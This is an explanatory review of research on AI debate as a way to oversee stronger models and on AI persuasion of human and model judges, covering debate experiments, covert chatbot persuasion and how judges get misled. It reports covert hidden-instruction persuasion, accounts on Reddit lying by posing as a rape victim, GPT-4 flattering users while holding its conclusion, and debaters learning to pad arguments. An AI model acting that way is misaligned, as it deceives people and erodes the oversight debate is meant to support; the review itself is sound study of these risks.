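No published experiment appears to have used human judges' verdicts to train debaters by reinforcement learning. Anthropic's 2023 report listed experiments with human judges as a next step, but later work has mostly used model judges and questions with known answers. For example, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning in *When Debate Fails* to test prover-estimator debate on reasoning tasks with checkable answers, and they describe the problem they found as incentive misalignment.

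Arnesen and colleagues' judge model imitates people's verdicts on debates from before the debaters were trained, so it may be wrong about how people would react to arguments optimised to win. The model's accuracy rose by 4 points, but we can't infer from this that people would also judge the trained debaters more accurately.

The cost of using human judges is an obstacle, but perhaps not a decisive one. The Qwen experiment ran 512 debates per training step, or about 51,000 over 100 steps. If a person needed five minutes to judge each debate, this would take about 4,300 hours. Fifty people working at once could finish a step in under an hour and the whole run in about 85 hours. A large developer could afford that, at least for short debates. Human judging would be infeasible for the tasks Kenton and colleagues have in mind, where a single attempt can run to millions of tokens.

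A cheaper experiment would keep the model judge for training and use human judges only for the final evaluation. Researchers could show people debates by the same model from before and after training, without saying which is which, and count how often people accept wrong solutions and reject correct ones. This would show whether capitals and long critiques work on people. It would not reveal tricks that work only on people, because a debater cannot learn those from a model judge.

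## Does hearing an opponent protect the judge?

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. They argued that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, because a liar has to keep a whole case consistent under attack, while an opponent only has to find one false step and show it to the judge. If so, a trick that works in a one-sided conversation should stop working once an opponent earns a reward for pointing it out.

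"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two programs that could see the whole image argued for different digits by taking turns revealing single pixels to a judge that saw nothing else. With six pixels revealed, the judge's accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but couldn't invent any, so the experiment tested selective evidence but not lying.

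Irving and Amanda Askell raised the main worry a year later, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. An opponent can point out a false step, but the judge still has to recognise it as false. A judge who trusts the more confident speaker, or who favours what they already believed, may still side with the liar after the opponent points out the lie. Irving and Askell proposed testing this in experiments, with people as the debaters until models were good enough.

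Jones and colleagues found that an adviser with no opponent can be about as persuasive when wrong as when right if people are unsure of the answer. Learning the right answer after each conversation did protect people. They then followed the advice 67% of the time when the adviser had always been right and 21% of the time when it had always been wrong. In a debate, the opponent has to provide some of that protection before the judge decides.

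### Stories the judge cannot read

The first tests with human judges found no benefit from hearing an opponent. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and others had people who knew a long passage write arguments for a right and a wrong answer to a hard question about it. Other people, who had not read the whole passage, answered no more accurately with a pair of these arguments than without them. Relevant extracts from the passage did help them. The group later added a second round, with counterarguments, and accuracy still stayed about the same.

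Julian Michael and others got a better result a year later in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They used skilled human debaters, longer exchanges and a judge who saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Judges were right in 84% of these debates, compared with 74% of consultancies with a human consultant, a difference that was only just significant (*p* = 0.04).

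Good judges seem to have gained the most from debate. The top two made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. However, the top two had co-written the study, so they knew the procedure unusually well. The researchers thought more careful judging would have prevented many of the errors in debates, but not those in consultancies.

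Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when language models argued instead of people. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. The models of the time were poor debaters. For their length, they quoted less than half as much evidence as people did, and 35% of what they quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. They were also bad at defending wrong answers, so a lone consultant was less likely to mislead the judge.

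Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, again hid the story from the judge, then tested the effect of making the debaters more persuasive. They did this without training the debaters, mainly by having a model judge pick the best of *n* candidate arguments. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, up from 60% without any arguments, and model judges reached 76%, up from 48%.

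Selecting debaters for persuasiveness made judges more accurate, while selecting consultants for it made them less accurate. This also held for judges whose preferences were not used in the selection. It is the best early evidence for the original hope, because it suggests that pressure to win improves arguments for the truth more than arguments against it, at least when the judge hears both sides. Human judges were also better calibrated after a debate.

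The judges in these experiments lacked the text, so a debater could help them by quoting the right sentence. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that some of the advantage came from finding evidence rather than exposing bad arguments. Parrish's result with extracts fits this. A 2024 Google DeepMind study extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic, with model judges that could see the whole problem, and found smaller gains.

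### When the judge already has an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested judges on COVID-19, a subject people are more likely to have feelings about than the plot of a story they haven't read. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. The judges decided whether claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones, were true or false. Expert fact-checkers had labelled the 121 claims using scientific papers.

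Each judge gave a first verdict, talked for three rounds with either two copies of GPT-4o on opposite sides or one copy with an assigned side, and then gave a final verdict. Judges could ask questions, and all the models had reference sources to cite. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts before and after the conversation.

| Judges | Debate | Single adviser | Lead of debate at the end |
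|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical views | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 | 10.1 points |

Debate had a clear advantage over a lone adviser among judges with mainstream views, but its advantage among sceptics was not statistically significant. Both groups gained about seven points from debate (first column), but the lone adviser made mainstream judges worse and sceptics somewhat better.

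An adviser did the most harm by arguing for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one. Mainstream judges kept the right answer in only 39.5% of these sessions, and sceptics in 60.9%. Perhaps people who trust scientific authority are more easily persuaded by citations, whether or not the citations support the right answer. Overall, judges ended up agreeing with the lone adviser about 73% of the time, although the adviser was right only about half the time.

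Debate mainly kept judges from abandoning correct answers. Mainstream judges switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies, in which they talked with a single adviser. There is no sign that hearing an opponent helped judges who were confidently wrong. Of those who started out wrong and at least 70% confident, a third changed to the right answer after a debate, compared with 42% after a consultancy, though that difference could easily be chance.

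Debate also made the judges' stated confidence more accurate, though not by enough to make it useful. The Brier score is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancies, where they heard only one adviser, which is worse than always saying 50%. After debates they scored 0.231, which is only slightly better than always saying 50%.

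The published version adds climate claims, and Rahman and colleagues put debate's advantage at between 4 and 10 points across the two topics. The advantage was smaller on climate, at 3.8 points, but the lone advisers there argued for the right answer 92.5% of the time, which made them much harder to beat. Only 68 people produced all 896 COVID-19 sessions, so the exact figures for that topic are somewhat uncertain.

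### Research that confirms the answer

People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and to discount evidence that doesn't. This confirmation bias is a particular problem for a judge supervising an AI system, because the judge often knows the system's answer and expects it to be right. Recchia and colleagues examined whether people overcome this bias.

Recchia and colleagues began with an influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and others, in which people who could chat with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. On the questions testing factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model (4.5 on average, against 5.6), and those who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people simply answered when they knew and otherwise accepted what the model said,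 rather than cross-examining it and catching its errors, as the overall result seemed to show.

Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 65%, while a model is right 75% of the time on every kind of question. If the person answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers on the rest, the combined score is 30% plus 75% of the remaining 70%, or 82.5%. This is better than either scores alone, even though the person hasn't caught any errors on questions they couldn't already answer. The benefit disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person knows the answer to.

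The message counts are weak evidence for this explanation, since people probably also chat longer about harder questions. Two new experiments tested supervision more directly. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time on its own. People who only chatted with it scored 69%. Those who also read an argument for each answer, a minimal form of debate, scored 73%, still below the model they were supposed to be checking.

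The second experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. The freelancers stated how likely each answer was, read GPT-4's answer, revised their estimate, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half of them also received six questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

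Freelancers with the guidance were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so the freelancers would have done slightly better by accepting all of its answers without doing any research. The guidance was poor. For the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions in it would lead a layperson towards the right answer.

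More worryingly, research raised people's confidence in GPT-4's answers on average even when those answers were wrong, though by less than when they were right. One freelancer who accepted a wrong answer explained, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

Some of this is reasonable. Suppose that research turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and for no right ones. Someone who starts out 75% sure and finds no contradiction should become about 81% sure, even if the answer is wrong. But for the 30% of wrong answers where they find a contradiction, their confidence should fall to zero, which brings their average confidence in wrong answers down to about 57%. A well-calibrated judge shouldn't expect to become more confident in wrong answers on average. The freelancers did become more confident in them, which suggests that they either missed contradictions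 or took finding nothing as stronger evidence than it was. But the model got only 12 questions wrong, and the internet may be misleading on those questions too.

An opponent would have a reason to bring up the evidence these people failed to find. This experiment did not include one, so it shows the problem debate is meant to solve but does not test whether debate solves it. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with any such procedure than with a frontier model that simply argued for the answer it believed. Rahman and colleagues' climate result comes close to such a test, since their advisers were nearly always right.

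### When a critic helps a model judge

Elasky and colleagues compared debate with this harder baseline, using weaker models to judge stronger models' solutions to programming and logic problems. The proposer defended its solution in both versions, and in the debate version a critic, another copy of the same model, also gave its view.

The judges' score was macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. Adding the critic raised this score by 14.0 points with Gemini models, 15.7 with Claude models and 14.0 with the larger Qwen pair, though the Qwen gain fell to 7.3 with a simpler prompt. The critic made no difference with the other two pairs. Where it helped, the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points, and they rejected right solutions about as often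 as before.

The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections rather than accepting them on trust. In the three successful pairs, the judge did its own checking in 91 to 100% of the debates that ended in a correct verdict. In the other two pairs, checking fell when a critic joined, from 82% to 31% in one and from 67% to 53% in the other.

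Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. The two conditions either both held or both failed in every pair, so their effects can't be separated. The pairs that benefited were also the most capable. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) later added three pairings on mathematics problems. The table compares judges who saw only the solution, the solution and the proposer's further defence, or the solution and a full debate.

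| Task | Debater and judge | Solution alone | With defence | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
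| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of these eight as gains because they compare debate with the proposer's defence. On mathematics, though, that defence lowered the judges' scores by 7 to 11 points. For gpt-oss, debate only returned the judge's score to its level before anyone argued. An opponent can therefore look useful when it only cancels the effect of the proposer's argument, and a developer could get the same result by not letting the proposer argue.

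The second condition also looks less certain than it did at first. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of cases it got right) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Questions the critic gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too, but Elasky and colleagues think their judges were probably mostly accepting a better classifier's answers without checking them. Relying on the critic this way works as long as the critic is honest.

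The critic in these experiments had no reason to be dishonest, because it could agree with the proposer and gained nothing by winning. A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that this was closer to a grader with an assistant than to a debate, and that macro-F1 might overstate the procedure's benefit. Elasky and colleagues replied by reporting plain accuracy, which rose by 8 to 11 points in the three original successes and by 2.5 and 5 points in the two on mathematics. The first objection stands, since training a critic to win made it attack nearly everything.

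Competition between two sides can also create a new error. In an earlier programming experiment, Elasky and Nakasako had two models each propose a solution and argue for it. When both solutions were wrong, the judge was correct only 11% of the time, compared with 62% in the one-sided version. Elasky and Nakasako think that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. The story and COVID-19 experiments could not have shown this problem because one side was always right.

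### What an opponent can point at

False claims are the easiest for an opponent to counter, because the opponent can point to one and the judge then has only that claim to check instead of all of them. This helps most when the claim is easy to check, as with a quotation that software can look up or a program the judge can run. A judge who can't check hears only one side's word against the other's, and may believe whichever side sounds better.

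An opponent can also weaken the effect of unearned confidence. If both debaters sound certain, the judge can't use certainty to choose between them. If one debater makes a confident error, the other can expose it immediately, which should make that debater less credible, as it did the confident witness in the car-accident experiment. An opponent can also counter selective evidence. A list of 20 facts that all point to "yes" is less impressive next to 20 that point to "no", and the opponent can add context that gives a suggestive fact an innocent explanation.

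Volume, repetition and complexity are different, because both debaters can use them at once. In the Bradley–Terry model from the first section, equal bonuses for both debaters cancel out. Suppose the better case gives the honest debater a lead of 1, so that it wins 73% of the time. If both debaters then make twice as many claims and the judge rewards both equally for it, the lead is still 1. But the judge now has twice as much to read in the same time. If this halves the weight the judge gives to the merits, the lead drops to 0.5 and the honest debater wins only 62% of the time.

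But if either debater cuts back its claims, it loses its bonus while its opponent keeps one. Training would therefore reward the honest debater for padding as much as the dishonest one, even when padding helps neither of them win.

Limits on length can help with the volume of argument. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rebuttals changed almost no verdicts, so a developer who only wants a verdict could drop them. Rebuttals may matter more when the critic is trained to win and its claims need answering. Limits on length help less with complexity, since a short argument can still be impossible to follow, and an opponent who knows that a long argument is wrong but cannot find the flaw has no specific error to show the judge.

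## Do results from persuading the public carry over to judges?

A judge has to decide who is right, whereas most people in the large experiments on AI persuasion only rated how much they agreed with a policy. The more the persuasion depended on that experimental setting, the less reliably the results predict what a trained arguer would learn.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared persuasion during everyday chatbot use with persuasion in the kind of conversation that experiments usually stage. They built a chatbot, and 3,160 recruits used it for about four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic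 came up naturally. Everyone else used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

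The gap arose partly because the covert arguments reached few people. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in that group never encountered the argument. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.136) for people who heard the argument because of the instruction. That is twice the overall figure but a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

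Forgetting may explain some of the rest. Among the 24% of people whose conversations offered an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey, the same estimate was 0.14. The covert arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. These explanations are tentative, because the researchers made the one-day comparison after seeing the data, and who was in it depended on what people chose to talk about. Hearing the covert argument more often did not seem to make it more persuasive. The third of users with the most predicted openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further.

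People in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were a little less willing to keep using it. The attempt to persuade was far more obvious in the open conversation. People rated that chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them than people who had a neutral chat rated theirs, and it still changed their opinions. So knowing that an arguer wants to win, as every debate judge does, is not much protection.

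An arguer trained to win approval may have a reason to hold back that one trained to change opinions does not. Velez and colleagues took the opening messages of 437 covert conversations, had the chatbot answer them again under the open-persuasion instruction, and scored both sets of replies with a public reward model. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher.

### What remains after ten months

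In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed people who had discussed British policy with an AI or a human persuader 5 to 10 months earlier. Among the 2,782 who responded, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up. In their separate experiment on charitable giving, neither AI nor professional canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

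According to the two-route account of persuasion, changes of opinion made without much thought should fade sooner. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that AI's long, rapid messages gave people less opportunity to criticise them, which would make AI's effect fade faster than that of human persuaders. Instead, AI kept about 14% of its effect and the human persuaders kept about 5%, although the human figure is too imprecise to say much about which fades faster.

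Changes in factual beliefs may last longer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which lowered their belief by about 20%. The reduction was still present two months later, according to *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026). But two months is much less than ten, and the model was arguing against theories that are mostly false, so what people read afterwards may have supported its case.

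### The sceptical reading

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the laboratory studies "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants have already agreed to give the AI their attention. In the 2026 US midterm elections, by contrast, one campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted with chatbots replied. Even if every voter who replied had moved by 12.9 points, the average shift across all targeted voters would have been about 0.2 points. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise considers persuasiveness the easy part, getting someone's attention difficult, and changing an opinion they already hold harder still.

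Tadepalli also points out that Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence because an advertisement isn't a conversation, and polls go wrong for many reasons that could easily hide a small effect.

One reply is that experiments may understate what AI persuaders can do. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o's arguments. In OpenAI's own test, contractors rated them at about the 78th percentile of human arguments. Researchers in Zurich then secretly posted the model's arguments on a Reddit forum where people ask others to challenge their views, and its accounts reached the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. The accounts also lied freely, for instance by posing as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. But the forum's readers had asked for counterarguments, so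 the trial doesn't resolve the point about attention. Linch still judges AI persuasion in general to be between the level of a typical person and a typical professional.

Human campaigners also struggle to reach people. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Velez and colleagues say they kept their covert instruction deliberately mild and did not train the model to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an effect people still show months later is hard to dismiss as careless answering or a wish to please the researchers.

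Both sides accept that AI can change people's opinions in conversations they have agreed to have. Much of this dispute is about how often people will listen.

### When listening is the job

No published experiment appears to have put the same AI arguments to judges and to the general public, so any comparison between them is an inference. A judge has to read the argument, so inattention gives little protection. Later forgetting gives no protection, because judges usually decide within minutes and the training algorithm rewards the arguer as soon as the verdict arrives, even if the judge would have changed their mind a month later. The effect of the single open conversation is therefore probably a better guide to judges than the effect of the eight covert weeks.

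A small change in belief can also change a verdict. A judge whose estimate that an answer is right rises from 48% to 52% will switch from rejecting it to accepting it. An arguer therefore needs to move an undecided judge only slightly, and judges are most often undecided on hard questions.

However, the laboratory figures mostly compare persuasion with no persuasion, whereas training compares one argument with another. If every argument on a question moved the judge by 13 points, training would give the arguer no reason to prefer any of them. How much better one way of arguing works than another is therefore more relevant. In the 2025 study of political persuasion, for example, telling models to give a lot of information moved people only about two points further than telling them to be persuasive. Such differences are much smaller than the effects of persuasion compared with none, but an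 arguer can still learn from them in training if they are consistent.

The type of question matters too. Whether a country should adopt a basic income depends partly on values, so no source can settle it. A judge of a factual question can sometimes look up the answer or test it, and may already know enough to reject a false claim. These advantages should help on questions within the judge's knowledge, but much less on questions where the arguer knows more, which are mostly the ones developers want debate for.

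### People argue back less with AI

Judges may also resist AI less than they would resist a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and tried to move everyone away from their initial position.

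People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their opinions more. They used fewer words such as "but" and "however" and gave fewer reasons for their own view. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought its position was fixed. Tomaino argues that people see little point in arguing with an AI they think won't change its position, and so miss the chance to strengthen their own view by defending it.

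AI's persuasive advantage over a supposed human shrank when the researchers told people that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading it. The advantage disappeared when people received a message they couldn't answer. But Tomaino is comparing AI with a supposed human, and the advantage may have disappeared because people resist a message from a person less when they can't reply. The result therefore doesn't show that people who only read, as some judges do, are harder to persuade than people who can reply.

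An organiser could ask judges to write down their objections before reaching a verdict, or tell judges who question the debaters to try to change the debaters' minds. Arguing back would protect judges who start with the right answer, but it could entrench those who start with the wrong one, because it defends whatever they already believed. The opposing debater may be a better source of objections, because it raises them whatever the judge believed at the start.

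Questioning the arguer also gives it more chances to persuade. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* summarises a study of 72 consultants who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. When they questioned its recommendation, it added supporting statistics. When they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and used a wider range of appeals, but kept its original conclusion. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much this persuasion changed the consultants' decisions. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants often gave in when users objected, so whether a model keeps its position probably depends on the task.

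### Expertise, pay and time

Knowing more about an issue seems to help people resist AI persuasion only a little. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among people who knew more. These figures measure AI's lead, not its whole effect, and the participants were members of the public, not specialists. In a separate experiment, specialists did better at discounting irrelevant neuroscience, but it tested only one easily recognised trick within their own field.

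Choosing judges who like to think hard might backfire. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) reports that people stayed fairly close to their initial opinions over repeated conversations with AI, but some were more susceptible. These people tended to trust language models more, to be more agreeable and extraverted, and to score higher on need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking. Perhaps people who enjoy thinking engage more with an argument full of information. But the finding is a correlation from conversations about social issues, and a judge who enjoys checking facts may behave differently.

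People who are paid to be accurate can still be persuaded of wrong answers. Liu and colleagues paid quiz takers for correct answers and warned them that their partner's input might not be helpful, but the quiz takers accepted nearly half of the wrong answers that Claude argued for. The experiment had no unpaid group, so payment may have made them more careful. The quiz takers were also not allowed to search the web, whereas a developer could give judges sources.

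Some quiz takers were much harder to mislead than others. The percentage of Claude's wrong answers that a person accepted had a standard deviation of about 32 points. With only about five such questions per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly 23 points. Real differences between people would then have a standard deviation of around 20 points, which is large enough that it is worth selecting judges by their past accuracy. But some of the resistant people may have known more of the answers, and they would lose that advantage on questions outside their knowledge.

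Practice can help judges if they are told the right answers afterwards. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, students followed a consistently wrong adviser much less often once they had feedback after each conversation. But they may have learned to distrust that adviser rather than to recognise bad arguments. Distrusting a particular adviser is little help to a judge choosing between two answers from the same model.

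The evidence on time is the thinnest. Slowing the AI down to the pace of human debaters removed its lead over them, but the researchers also shortened its messages, so people had both more time and less to read. An experiment that gave some judges five minutes and others an hour with the same arguments would separate the two effects. Extra time also helps little if judges have no good way to use it. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each question and did no better than if they had accepted all of GPT-4's answers.

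How judges use their time may matter as much as how much they have. When people judged each claim's truth on first reading, repetition had almost no effect, even for claims they could not check. A developer could easily instruct every judge to do this. Doing so would not show them whether a new, plausible claim is false, and it would help least when an arguer makes more claims than they have time to consider.
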